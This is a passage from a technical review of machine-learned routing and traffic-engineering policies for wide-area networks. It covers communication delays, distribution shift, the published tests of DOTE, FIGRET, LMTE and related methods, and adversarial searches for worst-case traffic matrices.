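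Boltres and colleagues trained LOGGIA, their link-weight policy, in a packet-level simulator that includes these delays and is based on the widely used ns-3. Each run covers two seconds of network operation in 400 steps of 5 milliseconds. At every step the routers record their queues, link loads and losses, and this information reaches other routers after the delay of the links it crosses. On a five-node test network, the most distant router was 8 milliseconds from the central one, so its report arrived two steps late. The simulated network keeps running while the policy computes, and new routes take effect only when the computation is finished.

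Boltres and colleagues compared four arrangements:

- **Bird's-eye:** One controller sees the whole network instantly. This is impossible in practice, but shows how well the policy could do without delays.
- **Central controller:** One router collects all the reports, computes the routes and sends them to the other routers.
- **Central view:** One router collects the reports and sends the combined picture to all the others, which compute their own routes.
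- **Fully local:** Every router collects reports from all the others and computes its own routes.

In the fully local arrangement, routers still use information from the whole network, but nothing has to travel through a central point first.

The tests used a 12-node version of Google's B4 network, the 27-node 2001 version of GEANT, and synthetic networks of 5 to 100 nodes. Four fifths of the flows used TCP, and the rest sent at a constant rate. The traffic was heavy enough that fixed routes could not avoid packet loss. LOGGIA first learned to imitate a shortest-path protocol and then improved by reinforcement learning, with the amount of data delivered as its reward. Boltres and colleagues trained it eight times from different random starting points and tested each version on 30 traffic sequences not used in training.

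They compared LOGGIA with shortest-path routing, using three standard ways of setting link weights, and with three earlier neural methods (MAGNNETO, FieldLines and M-Slim). The table gives the median amount of data delivered in two seconds, with the difference from the best shortest-path method in brackets.

| Method | B4 | GEANT |
|---|---|---|
| Best shortest-path method | 329.5 MB | 441.9 MB |
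| LOGGIA | 333.4 MB (+1.2%) | 460.7 MB (+4.3%) |
| MAGNNETO | 311.6 MB (−5.4%) | 420.9 MB (−4.7%) |
| M-Slim | 311.0 MB (−5.6%) | 438.2 MB (−0.8%) |
| FieldLines | 296.2 MB (−10.1%) | 450.3 MB (+1.9%) |

Boltres and colleagues conclude that earlier neural methods fail to beat shortest-path routing once the simulator enforces realistic delays. This is true of all three methods on B4, but on GEANT the median for FieldLines is higher than that of the best shortest-path method. The comparison also somewhat favours LOGGIA, because each earlier method kept its own training procedure and the papers that introduced them ignored communication delays. The results therefore show more clearly that training without delays is dangerous than that the methods themselves are weak.

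On B4, LOGGIA beat shortest-path routing in only two arrangements, the fully local one and the bird's-eye one, which is impossible in practice. The arrangements ranked the same on GEANT. A central controller adds a second journey, because routes have to travel out after reports travel in. It also has to compute routes for every pair of routers, which takes much longer as the network grows, whereas a local router computes only its own. Although the local arrangement worked best in use, LOGGIA learned as well or slightly better when trained with a central view.

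Shorter steps do not by themselves solve the problem of delay. A controller that acts every five minutes has data on the full effect of each decision before it makes the next, but a policy that acts every 5 milliseconds, with reports that take 8 milliseconds to arrive, must act again before it has data on how its last decision affected the far end of the network. On B4, LOGGIA delivered slightly more data with 2-millisecond steps than with 5-millisecond steps, but results with the shorter steps varied more between training runs.

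Computing time also affects delivery. On GEANT, LOGGIA took 7.5 milliseconds on average to compute routes, longer than the 5-millisecond step. In the main tests, Boltres and colleagues counted only a fifth of the computing time, assuming that special hardware could speed it up. When they counted all of it in a separate test on GEANT, average delivery fell from 451.0 to 440.6 MB, about the same as with shortest-path routing. A faster processor cut the computing time to 5.0 milliseconds and raised delivery to 444.6 MB. These figures are means and those in the table are medians, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the advantage of about 4% depends on faster hardware.

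Frequent route changes also caused receivers to discard some packets. When a connection moves to a faster path, later packets can overtake earlier ones, and in this simulator the receiver discards TCP packets that arrive out of order. On B4, receivers discarded 9.6 MB under LOGGIA and 1.4 MB under shortest-path routing. On GEANT, they discarded 8.7 MB and 3.2 MB, respectively. LOGGIA still delivered more data overall.

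### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator assumes that links never fail and that every router has the complete topology. A failure moves traffic abruptly, and for a few milliseconds the routers have different information about which links exist. If two routers each use the other as the next hop, packets circulate between them until they reach their hop limit. Only FieldLines lost packets this way in the tests, but the tests did not include failures.

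The simulation also sends the routers' reports over a separate channel with unlimited capacity, and it omits the time that real routers need to update their forwarding tables. Boltres and colleagues acknowledge that these updates can take several milliseconds on larger networks. They give the size of a compact report as 268 bytes plus 62 for each neighbouring router. On GEANT, sending a separate copy from every router to every other, 200 times a second, would take about 500 Mb/s in total, more than a quarter of the rate at which the simulated network delivered data. Compressing the reports or sending them less often would reduce the load, but routers would then be using older reports if they were sent less often.

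The comparison lacks a fixed set of link weights optimised for the expected traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of LOGGIA's gain comes from reacting to traffic and how much from better routes in general. A smaller experiment by the same group suggests that the distinction matters. In *Can Neural Networks Provide Latent Embeddings for Telemetry-Aware Greedy Routing?*, Boltres, Freymuth and Neumann (2026) counted how often policies changed their routes on a five-node network, using an earlier simulator without communication delays. M-Slim changed 22.8% of its next-hop choices every 5 milliseconds. It delivered 5% more data than a shortest-path protocol but dropped 2.9% of the data, compared with 0.5% for the protocol. Placer, their new policy, delivered 13% more than the protocol while changing fewer than 1% of its choices. It received the same kind of telemetry but learned to ignore nearly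 all of it. Among eight training runs of one version, those whose routes changed more often delivered much less data. The best learned policy in this experiment was almost static, though the network was tiny.

### RedTE: deciding from local measurements

In *RedTE* (2024), a learned agent on each router sets the traffic split using only what that router can measure, so it does not have to wait for reports from distant routers. The agents train together by reinforcement learning, so each learns to make decisions that suit the whole network. The full cycle from measurement to new split takes less than 100 milliseconds. Most traffic bursts last less than a second, but Ghavidel and colleagues note that a central controller can take minutes to react.

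The test of RedTE used real routers on a WAN linking data centres in six cities. Compared with existing methods, RedTE reduced the MLU by 37.4%, enough to bring a link from 120% of its capacity down to 75%, and reduced the average queue length by 78.9%. The test provides stronger evidence about timing than a simulation can, because the measurements, computation and table updates took as long as they do on real equipment. However, the paper's abstract mentions no customer traffic, so the test is not a record of safe operation in production. The results also don't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of speed, since any reasonable method that responds in 100 milliseconds has an advantage over one that responds after the burst has ended.

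Local measurements are recent but incomplete. If the long path in the two-path example is congested at its far end, the router at site A may measure only a lightly loaded first link. Its agent has to rely on what usually happened further along the path during training. What the agent learned applies to one network, and Boltres and colleagues point out that RedTE needs new training for each topology.

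The agents also do not communicate while they operate, so they could all move their traffic at once, as the ARPANET's routers did. Suppose two routers each send 6 Gb/s over the short path and both detect that it is overloaded. If each acts as though the other's traffic will stay, each moves all 6 Gb/s, and the long path receives 12 Gb/s. Joint training can lead each agent to move only half of its traffic, provided that the other agents behave as they did in training.

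Conventional methods can offer firmer assurance against oscillation. *Walking the Tightrope* proves the stability of TeXCP, which adjusts traffic splits in response to load without any learning. The proof covers only a model of the network, but it can rule out sustained oscillation under stated conditions, including untested ones. LOGGIA has no such proof, and the evidence for its stability comes from simulated runs of two seconds each.

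## Why policies fail on traffic unlike their training data

Even a policy that never explores and always receives fresh measurements can overload a link if traffic differs from its training data. Suppose that in every training matrix, the long path in the two-path example carried only traffic from A to B. An even split was always best, so the policy learned x = 0.5. If 6 Gb/s of other traffic then appears on the long path and the policy keeps x = 0.5, the long path receives 12 Gb/s, a fifth more than its capacity, while the short path carries 6 Gb/s. At x = 0.75, each path would carry 9 Gb/s.

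Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It also affects conventional controllers, because their demand forecasts rely on past data. But once the traffic matrix includes the new demand, a linear-program solver returns x = 0.75 even if it has never received such a matrix before, while a learned policy may return a different value.

### What training leaves open

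The policy's response to new traffic can depend on parts of the model that training never adjusted. Suppose the policy receives the other traffic on the long path, b Gb/s, as an input and computes

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·b))

where w is a weight that starts at a random value and that training can change. If b is 0 in every training matrix, x is 0.5 for any w. Changing w then has no effect on the loss (the quantity that training minimises), so w keeps its random starting value.

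The value of w starts to matter when b rises to 6. A weight of 0.18 gives x = 0.75, which is ideal. A weight of −0.1 gives x = 0.35 and puts almost 14 Gb/s on the long path, while a weight of 0.5 gives x = 0.95 and puts 11.4 Gb/s on the short one. Only weights between about 0.12 and 0.27 avoid an overload, yet a policy with any of these weights, inside or outside that range, would score perfectly on past traffic. Real policies have many thousands of weights, and few of their inputs stay at zero throughout training, but the same problem arises with combinations of demands that were missing from the training data.

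Training can also produce a policy that handles some traffic badly even though the data included it, because training minimises the average loss. Suppose the extra 6 Gb/s appears without warning in 10% of intervals, so the policy has to use one x for both conditions. At x = 0.5, the MLU is 0.6 in most intervals and 1.2 in the rest, an average of 0.66. At x = 0.75, it is always 0.9. Training therefore selects x = 0.5, and would do so until the extra traffic appeared in half of all intervals. If it appeared in 40% of them, x = 0.5 would overload the long path 40% of the time and still have the lower average, 0.84. The learning works correctly here, but the loss is flawed because it treats a rise in MLU from 0.9 to 1.2 as no worse than a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

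A policy whose inputs distinguish the two conditions can learn a split for each, given enough examples. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute intervals, and a four-hour event fills 48 of them. Lowering the MLU by 0.3 throughout that event would lower the yearly average by only 0.00014, so better routing during the event would barely improve the training objective.

Overfitting is a separate fault: a model learns accidental details of its training matrices and does worse on new ones, even from the same regime. Designers can check for it by testing the model on matrices from the training period that they kept out of training, but they need matrices from another period or regime to check for the effects of distribution shift.

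### Drift, bursts, new topologies and inaccurate simulators

Traffic can differ from the training data in several ways. The table shows four of them applied to a policy that has learned x = 0.5.

| Cause | Change in the two-path example | MLU at x = 0.5 | Lowest possible MLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Other traffic on the long path grows by 0.5 Gb/s a month for eight months | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sudden burst | 6 Gb/s of other traffic appears on the long path within one interval | 1.2 | 0.9 |
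| Changed topology | The long path loses half its capacity | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Inaccurate simulator | The simulator left out 5 Gb/s of backup traffic on the long path | 1.1 | 0.85 |

Drift is the easiest of these to manage because the operator has months to notice it and retrain the policy. A burst doesn't leave time for either. The controller sets the shares for an interval before it has measured that interval's traffic. Even a policy trained on many similar bursts will therefore miss the start of a new one, and so will a conventional solver.

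A topology change may leave the traffic matrix the same, so a policy whose only input is traffic cannot respond to it. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator is wrong from its first day in use, and further tests in the same simulator will not expose the error. The earlier neural methods that Boltres and colleagues tested probably had this problem, since their designers had trained them without communication delays.

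### From forecasting demand to learning routes

The idea of learning a routing policy from past demand is older than most of the schemes that now use it. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Routing* (2017), Valadarsky, Schapira and colleagues asked whether past demand contains enough information to choose good routes for the next interval. They began with the obvious approach of forecasting the next traffic matrix and then computing the best routing for it.

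Valadarsky and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network to forecast the next traffic matrix in artificial sequences. In the regular sequences, the matrices repeated in a cycle or each one was the average of those before it. In the others, the researchers drew every matrix independently from a fixed probability distribution. Only one of the three networks did fairly well on the regular sequences, and it could forecast a cycle only if the cycle was no longer than the history it received. All three failed on the independent matrices, which is unsurprising because earlier draws carry no information about the next one.

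A controller can still route such traffic well if one set of shares suits most of the matrices that are likely to occur. Valadarsky and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose the routing directly from the last ten matrices. The reward was the negative of the ratio between the MLU and the lowest possible MLU. Their first policy produced separate shares for every router and destination. After more than 700 passes over the training data, its MLU was still more than nine times the optimum.

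They then reduced the output to one weight per link. Each router used these weights to find the distance to the destination through each of its neighbours, and divided traffic in proportion to e^(−2 × distance). For example, if the distances through two neighbours were 1 and 2, the router sent 88% of the traffic through the first and 12% through the second. The policy learned much faster with this design.

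Valadarsky and colleagues compared the policy with oblivious routing on a small network of 12 nodes and 32 links. Oblivious routing is a fixed routing that minimises the worst case over all possible traffic matrices. The policy came close to it on one type of synthetic traffic and clearly beat it on another, in which some pairs of sites sent far more than the rest. Oblivious routing beat two methods that optimised link weights for recent matrices. The results are preliminary, and the same generator produced the training and test traffic. They suggest that past demand can guide routing while the traffic regime stays the same, but the experiments didn't include a change of regime.

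### DOTE's objective

Two of the same researchers later helped to develop DOTE, which Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*, tested on recorded traffic. DOTE drops reinforcement learning and uses the exact formula for the MLU. If D(t) is the traffic matrix in interval t, π the policy and θ its weights, training looks for the θ that minimises

E[ MLU( π_θ(D(t−1), ..., D(t−12)), D(t) ) ]

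The policy receives the last 12 matrices and sets all path shares before the next matrix is known. E is the expected value, which training estimates by averaging over recorded sequences of 13 matrices.

Perry and colleagues use a small example to explain the advantage of training a policy on outcomes over forecasting demand. Two sites each have a direct link to a third site and a detour through a fourth, and both detours share their last link. Every link has a capacity of 1. In each interval, one site, chosen at random, sends 1.67 units to the third site, and the other sends 0.83. The best forecast is the average, 1.25 units each, and the best routing for that forecast sends two thirds of the traffic directly. But one site always sends 1.67 units, so its direct link receives 1.11 units and overloads. If both sites send 60% directly, no link ever exceeds its capacity. A policy trained on outcomes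 learns the 60% split without forecasting which site will be busy.

The same example also shows how such a policy can fail. Suppose the regime changes and both sites now send 1.5 units. Each demand is within the policy's training range, but the combination is new. With 60% of traffic sent directly, the shared link receives 1.2 units and overloads. The split based on the old forecast, two thirds direct, would fill every link into the third site exactly to capacity.

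Perry and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to the lowest possible average maximum link utilization, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The proof also requires each sequence of 12 traffic matrices to be as likely in use as in the training data, an assumption they call fundamental to any data-driven approach to traffic engineering. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the proof does not cover the cases that matter most for safety. A policy that learns routes directly does not need a traffic forecast, but it still depends on past data.

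### DOTE's own tests of drift, noise and failures

The recorded traffic came from three networks: Abilene, a US research network with 11 nodes (four and a half months of data); GEANT, with 23 nodes (four months); and Microsoft's WAN, with on the order of a hundred nodes (months of data). Perry and colleagues trained DOTE on the first 75% of each record and tested it on the rest. It performed nearly as well as an oracle, a hypothetical controller that is always given the next traffic matrix in advance, and nearly always beat methods based on forecasts.

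They then measured how performance changed over four weeks without retraining. The table shows how far DOTE's average MLU was above the oracle's each week.

| Network and paths | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, eight shortest paths | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Abilene, paths with no link in common | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| GEANT, eight shortest paths | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
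| GEANT, paths with no link in common | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

When the goal was to carry as much traffic as possible, the loss on Abilene grew faster, from 1.6% to 6.2% with the eight shortest paths. On GEANT it stayed near 5%. Perry and colleagues conclude that retraining once a month could be enough.

This is encouraging for average performance, but a serious overload can have little effect on a weekly average. If DOTE produced twice the lowest possible MLU for three hours, or 36 of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, the weekly figure would rise by only about 1.8 percentage points, similar to many of the values in the table. The drift test also left out Microsoft's WAN, where traffic to and from customers is much less regular. Perry and colleagues report that some demands there exceeded 100 times their average for long periods.

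One test of DOTE simulated unexpected changes by multiplying every demand in the test matrices by its own random factor. With factors between 0.65 and 1.35, DOTE's MLU on GEANT was 3.8% above the oracle's on average, about 13% above at the 90th percentile and up to 28% above at the 99th. This is a fairly mild test, because independent changes largely cancel out. If a link carries 100 equal demands, noise of this size changes their total by only about 2%. A real event, such as an outage that redirects traffic from a whole region, raises many demands together.

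DOTE also performed well when links failed, although it had not trained on failures. When a path fails, the source divides that path's traffic among the remaining paths in proportion to their existing shares, so shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25 if the first path is lost. This rule does not account for how full the other paths are. Even so, in tests with random failures on Microsoft's WAN, DOTE outperformed a forecasting method that was given the list of failing links in advance. Perry and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors in forecast demand did more harm than the failures. The scores are relative to an oracle that also had information about the failures, so they measure how well DOTE used the remaining links, and a method could score well even if the reduced network was overloaded.

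### FIGRET: hedging against bursts

A policy can prepare for bursts without predicting them by spreading traffic over more paths, so that no single link takes all of the increase. But some of these paths are longer and use capacity on more links, which raises the maximum link utilization (MLU) at quiet times. *FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reduced this rise in MLU by mainly spreading traffic between the pairs of sites where it had varied most in the past.

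They define a path's sensitivity as its share divided by the capacity of its smallest link. At x = 0.9 in the two-path example, the short path has a sensitivity of 0.09, which means that each extra Gb/s of demand from A to B raises its utilisation by 0.09. At x = 0.5 the figure is 0.05. FIGRET trains on the same kind of data as DOTE but adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = MLU + Σ (variance of the pair's past demand × highest sensitivity among its paths)

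where the sum runs over all pairs of sites. A pair with steady demand adds little to the penalty, so the policy can leave its traffic on the best path.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three sites joined in a triangle by links of capacity 2. Three pairs of sites each normally send 1 unit, but in a burst one pair sends 4. The table gives the MLU for three ways of routing the traffic.

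| Routing | Normal traffic | Burst from the pair that often bursts | Burst from another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Every pair divided equally between two paths | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Only the often-bursting pair divided | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.19 |

The third method, which follows FIGRET's principle, performs best in the expected kind of burst and worst when a previously steady pair bursts. It therefore also depends on an assumption about the future, that the pairs that varied in the past are the ones that will vary later. It also would not help in the two-path example, because the extra 6 Gb/s comes from a pair that had always been silent and has only the long path, so the penalty would not move the traffic from A to B away from x = 0.5 during training.

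The main results come from traffic between server racks in two Meta data-centre clusters. Liu and colleagues count congestion as severe when the maximum link utilisation (MLU) is more than twice the lowest possible value. Compared with DOTE, FIGRET had 41% fewer severe cases in a cluster of database servers with 155 racks, and 53.9% fewer in a cluster of web servers with 324 racks. It also lowered the average MLU by 4.5% in the database cluster and 5.3% in the web cluster.

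Under this definition, an MLU of 0.41 is severe if 0.2 was possible, even though no link is overloaded and no packets are lost. The network was also partly hypothetical, because Liu and colleagues replaced the clusters' real layout with direct links between racks. They chose rack-level traffic as an example of the very bursty demand they had designed FIGRET to handle. On wide-area networks (WANs), where traffic combines many sources and is usually steadier, they claim only that FIGRET does no worse than DOTE. The reductions of 41% and 53.9% therefore give little indication of what a WAN operator would gain.

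Liu and colleagues also tested FIGRET when its assumption was violated, by adding the largest random fluctuations to the pairs that had varied least. With the strongest fluctuations, performance on the database racks fell by 38.6% on average, compared with 16.1% when the usual pairs fluctuated most. They expect such a reversal to be rare, because the order of pairs by variability was nearly the same in the training and test data (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order). But both sets came from a single day of traffic. In their drift test, a model trained on the first quarter of the data was only 2.5% worse on the last quarter, but the two quarters were half a day apart, so the test provides little evidence about changes over weeks or months.

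### The matrices furthest from training

In 2025, Devraj and colleagues compared DOTE with SYMPHONY, their own method for WANs divided into slices. SYMPHONY uses a conventional solver with an added penalty that prevents small changes in estimated demand from causing large changes in routing. It needs no training, so it cannot overfit to past traffic matrices.

The researchers compared DOTE with SYMPHONY on traffic from a commercial cloud WAN. They took 300 consecutive traffic matrices from the first quarter of the record, altered them slightly to imitate the differences between measurements by each slice's controller, and trained a separate DOTE model for every slice. They then tested both methods on two sets of 100 later matrices, one chosen at random and the other made up of those that differed most from the training data. When the gowas a low MLU, DOTE did about as well as SYMPHONY on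 the random matrices but worse on the unfamiliar ones. When the goal was to carry as much traffic as possible without congestion, SYMPHONY did better even on the random matrices.

This is more direct evidence of distribution shift than DOTE's weekly averages, because it separates familiar traffic from unfamiliar traffic. But the test favours SYMPHONY in two ways. DOTE had only 300 consecutive matrices to learn from, whereas Perry and colleagues used records with tens of thousands. At five-minute intervals, 300 matrices would cover 25 hours, too short to include both a weekday and a full weekend. The test also used a sliced network with conflicting controllers, a problem that SYMPHONY addresses and DOTE does not.

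Devraj and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between demands, but this does not reliably indicate how much the best routing changes. Doubling every demand produces a distant matrix, yet the path shares that minimize MLU stay the same. Swapping two large demands can change the matrix much less but could require completely different shares. The most distant matrices are therefore not necessarily the hardest for a policy, and finding the hardest requires a deliberate search.

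### LMTE: training on different months

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMTE*, built a learned routing policy around a large language model, hoping that the model's general training would help the policy handle unfamiliar conditions. Small neural networks convert the topology and recent traffic matrices into inputs the language model can process, and another small network turns its output into path shares. Only these small networks are trained on traffic. The language model, the first eight layers of LLaMA-3-8B, keeps the weights it learned from text.

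To test for drift, LMTE and FIGRET were trained on only the first, second or third quarter of each traffic record and tested on the last 15%. The table shows how much worse each version did than the same method trained on all three quarters.

| Network | Method | Trained on first quarter | Trained on second quarter | Trained on third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | LMTE | 6.9% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
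| Abilene | FIGRET | 10.5% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| CERNET | LMTE | 7.8% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| CERNET | FIGRET | 10.6% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| GEANT | LMTE | 15.3% | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| GEANT | FIGRET | 20.8% | 30.6% | 5.8% |

Using a language model reduced LMTE's losses but did not prevent them. LMTE lost less than FIGRET in every case, and less than 10% everywhere except on GEANT. Yuan and colleagues attribute the exception to a highly imbalanced data distribution. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that traffic on GEANT changed around the middle of the record, because both methods did badly when trained only on data from the first half and much better when trained on the third quarter.

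These losses have two possible causes. Every version had only a third as much data, and the versions trained on the first or second quarter also lacked the most recent data. Comparing the first quarter with the third isolates the effect of age, since both contain the same amount of data. For LMTE, the loss was larger with the older quarter by 3.1 percentage points on Abilene, 4.6 on CERNET (a Chinese research network) and 12.8 on GEANT. But FIGRET's worst result on CERNET came from the most recent quarter, so age was evidently not the only factor. Training on an unusual quarter can hurt a policy's performance even when the quarter is recent.

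FIGRET's losses here are far larger than the 2.5% in its designers' test. The results don't conflict, because the designers' test covered a single day in data centres, while this one used longer records from wide-area networks (WANs). This test is more relevant to a WAN operator. The drift table omits DOTE, so it can't show how DOTE compares.

Yuan and colleagues also found that DOTE and FIGRET did unusually badly on CERNET in the ordinary comparison, and suggest that both models had overfitted to the network's past traffic. That is plausible for a network with only 14 nodes and changeable demand. But if the test data came later than the training data, drift in the traffic could produce the same result. Testing on traffic matrices held back from the training period would help to distinguish overfitting from drift.

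As in the tests of FIGRET and SYMPHONY, the designers of the winning method ran the comparison. Yuan and colleagues also added random link failures and traffic bursts to LMTE's training, with a probability of 10%, which the published versions of DOTE and FIGRET do not train on. Still, in a separate experiment, versions of LMTE with a language model did better than a version without one, so the extra training is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

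### New links and nodes

A policy such as DOTE has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and training ties each one to a particular pair of nodes or a particular path. GEANT's 23 nodes form 506 source-destination pairs, so 12 traffic matrices supply 6,072 inputs, and eight paths per pair require 4,048 outputs. If the operator adds one node, there are 552 pairs, and the old model has no inputs or outputs for the 46 new ones. Even if the number of nodes stays the same, an output may correspond to a different path after the operator recalculates the paths.

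The model doesn't receive link capacities either. It learns them indirectly, from how different shares affected the MLU during training. If the long path in the two-path example loses half its capacity, the inputs don't change, so the policy still chooses x = 0.5. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that DOTE has no built-in knowledge of the topology and suggest a graph neural network as an improvement.

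A graph neural network starts with a short list of numbers for each node or link, such as its capacity. It then updates each list several times by combining it with those of its neighbours, using the same formula everywhere in the network. Because the formula does not depend on the number of nodes, the model can accept a new topology without retraining. It can also learn a general rule, such as dividing traffic in proportion to capacity, which would give x = 2/3, the ideal split in this case, when the long path is reduced to 5 Gb/s. LMTE uses a graph neural network to describe the topology, and when Yuan and colleagues removed it, the MLU after two link failures rose by 10%.

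A model that accepts a new topology may still route traffic poorly on it. If every training network had plenty of spare capacity, the model was never trained on a network that is nearly full. HARP and Geminet both accept changed topologies, but even Geminet's maximum link utilization on the changing version of GEANT was occasionally 28% or more above the optimum, so an operator would still need some spare capacity to absorb the model's errors.

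Some designers avoid graph neural networks. *FIGRET* (Liu et al.) argues that these networks add computation and memory use without a clear benefit, because a simpler network can learn the relationship between path shares and MLU. This argument is reasonable for a topology that rarely changes, but less so for a WAN whose links and nodes change often.

### What synthetic traffic hides

Operators rarely publish traffic records, so many researchers generate traffic with a gravity model, in which the demand between two sites depends on each site's total traffic. The generated traffic has realistic proportions but lacks the irregular behaviour of real traffic. Liu and colleagues compared each traffic matrix with the 12 before it and found that recorded traffic on GEANT is usually similar to its recent past but occasionally very different. Traffic from the gravity model had no such exceptions,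 and every method they tested on it came close to the optimum.

Whether test traffic is recorded or synthetic can affect an assessment of safety, as DOTE's noise test shows. Perry and colleagues applied the same random changes, up to 35% in either direction, to recorded traffic on GEANT and synthetic traffic on Cogentco, a network of 197 nodes. At the 99th percentile, DOTE's MLU was up to 28% above the oracle's on GEANT but only 1.4% above it on Cogentco. The networks also differ in size and layout, so the source of the traffic may not explain the whole difference. Still, an operator might leave a few per cent of spare capacity based on the Cogentco result alone, but almost 30% based on the GEANT result.

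## Testing a policy for its worst cases

Researchers usually test a learned policy on traffic matrices that they kept out of training, and report the average result. A high average can hide a disastrous case. If a policy matches the best possible routing on 999 matrices and carries only half as much traffic on one more, its average score is 99.95%. The test may also miss such a matrix. If one interval in 10,000 is dangerous, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen matrices has a 90% chance of including none, but a network that runs all year will encounter about ten. Jay, Godfrey and Schapira (2026) make a similar criticism about protocols that control sending rates, which designers test mostly on hand-made cases and recorded data.

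The alternative is adversarial input search, in which a program looks for the traffic the policy handles worst. The program simulates an attacker, but the traffic it finds could also arise by accident.

### The performance gap

An overloaded link does not prove that the policy chose badly, because every routing overloads something when demand is high enough. Testers therefore compare the policy with the best routing for the same traffic matrix:

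performance gap = MLU under the policy − lowest possible MLU

Some papers divide the two figures instead of subtracting them. When the goal is to carry as much traffic as possible, the usual definition is

performance gap = (traffic the best routing carries − traffic the policy carries) / total capacity of all links

In the earlier case with 6 Gb/s of other traffic on the long path, a policy that keeps x = 0.5 has an MLU of 1.2 when 0.9 is possible, so the gap is 0.3. By the second definition, the gap is 10%, because the long path drops 2 Gb/s that the best routing would carry and the total capacity is 20 Gb/s.

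### Searching step by step

The tester first decides which traffic matrices to permit. In the two-path example, the tester could permit every matrix with 12 Gb/s from A to B and 0 to 6 Gb/s of other traffic, b, on the long path.

The program then searches for the permitted matrix with the largest gap. For the policy x = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·b)) from the previous section, with w = −0.1, the gap is zero at b = 0. Raising b to 1 raises the policy's MLU by 0.13 but the lowest possible MLU by only 0.05, so the gap grows and the program keeps raising b. It stops at the limit, b = 6, where the policy's MLU is 1.37 and the lowest possible MLU is 0.9.

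Finally, someone has to judge whether the result is realistic. If the other traffic comes from a site whose only link carries 2 Gb/s, b can never reach 6, so the tester should narrow the permitted set.

Simple searches often fail when there are hundreds of demands. Hill climbing, for example, makes a small change to the matrix and keeps it if the gap grows. But the gap may be zero over large parts of the permitted set, where small changes don't show which way to search. *MetaEase* (2026) demonstrates this on a network of four nodes and five demands. Hill climbing found no gap from any of four random starting points in 20 minutes each, but found a large one in five minutes from a carefully chosen start.

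### Conventional methods have bad cases too

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) built a more systematic search called MetaOpt, which they describe in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. They applied it to conventional heuristics, the fast approximations operators use when an exact solution takes too long.

MetaOpt treats the search as an optimisation on two levels. The outer problem chooses the traffic matrix that maximises the gap. Two inner problems compute the best routing and the heuristic's routing for that matrix. Standard solvers accept only one level, but simply merging the levels would let the solver widen the gap by giving the heuristic a worse routing than it would produce. MetaOpt avoids this by replacing an inner problem with a set of equations and inequalities that only its true solution satisfies. The solver can then vary the traffic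 and the routings together, while the heuristic's routing remains one that the heuristic would produce. This works for heuristics that a user can write as a convex optimisation (a class that includes linear programs) or as a list of constraints.

One of the heuristics was demand pinning, which Microsoft used on its WAN. It sends every demand up to a certain size over its shortest path and optimises only the larger ones. Namyar and colleagues give an example with five nodes and a threshold of 50 units. Node 1 has 50 units to send to node 3, and the shortest path runs through node 2 over two links of capacity 100. Node 1 also has 100 units to send to node 2, and node 2 has 100 to send to node 3. Demand pinning puts the 50 units on the shortest path, which leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units. The best routing sends the small demand over a detour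 and carries all 250 units.

On the 197-node Cogentco network, Namyar and colleagues found a gap of 33.9% of total capacity for demand pinning and 20% for POP, which splits the demands randomly into groups and solves each group separately with an equal share of every link's capacity. When they allowed only matrices in which few pairs of sites communicate, as is common in real networks, the gaps shrank by less than 1%. These figures are lower bounds, since a matrix with a larger gap may exist.

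The researchers also used the search results to repair the rule. The bad matrices had small demands on long paths, so the repaired rule pins a demand only if its shortest path has few links. This made the gap about 12 times smaller. Engineers can rarely repair a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on thousands of weights rather than one readable rule.

### Searching through a neural network

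*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to learned policies, using a method that does not need an exact mathematical model of every component. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a gradient analysis of the whole system. Such a search keeps the policy's weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each demand would alter the gap, as in the two-path example above.

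The 2024 team used this method and found that a state-of-the-art learned TE system could perform six times worse than the optimum, far worse than its designers had reported. If performance is measured by MLU, a result six times the optimum means that at least one link is overloaded whenever the lowest possible MLU is above 0.17. But the factor of six comes from one extreme input and doesn't measure how often such traffic would occur.

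*MetaEase* later trained DOTE on Abilene to 99.95% accuracy on test traffic, then looked for matrices on which DOTE carried much less traffic than the best routing. Its search found a gap of 73.1% of total capacity, the 2024 method found 71.8%, and random sampling found 63.0%. For demand pinning on the same network, the *MetaEase* search found a gap of 21.9%, but only 0.5% when it started from random matrices. Bad traffic was therefore much easier to find for DOTE than for demand pinning.

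The comparison makes DOTE look worse than it would in normal use, partly because the test permitted a very wide range of traffic matrices, with any demand allowed to reach twice the average link capacity. Traffic that crosses two links uses capacity on both, so if total capacity counts each direction of a link separately, a gap of 73.1% is possible only when the best routing sends traffic over fewer than 1.4 links on average. The worst matrix must therefore consist mostly of traffic between neighbouring sites, at volumes that would fill most of the network.

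The other reason is that DOTE normally sets its traffic shares before the next traffic matrix is known, while demand pinning and the best routing both use that matrix. If a search can pair any history with any new matrix, part of the gap it finds comes from demand that the history doesn't predict, which would also hurt a conventional forecast.

### Limiting the search to plausible traffic

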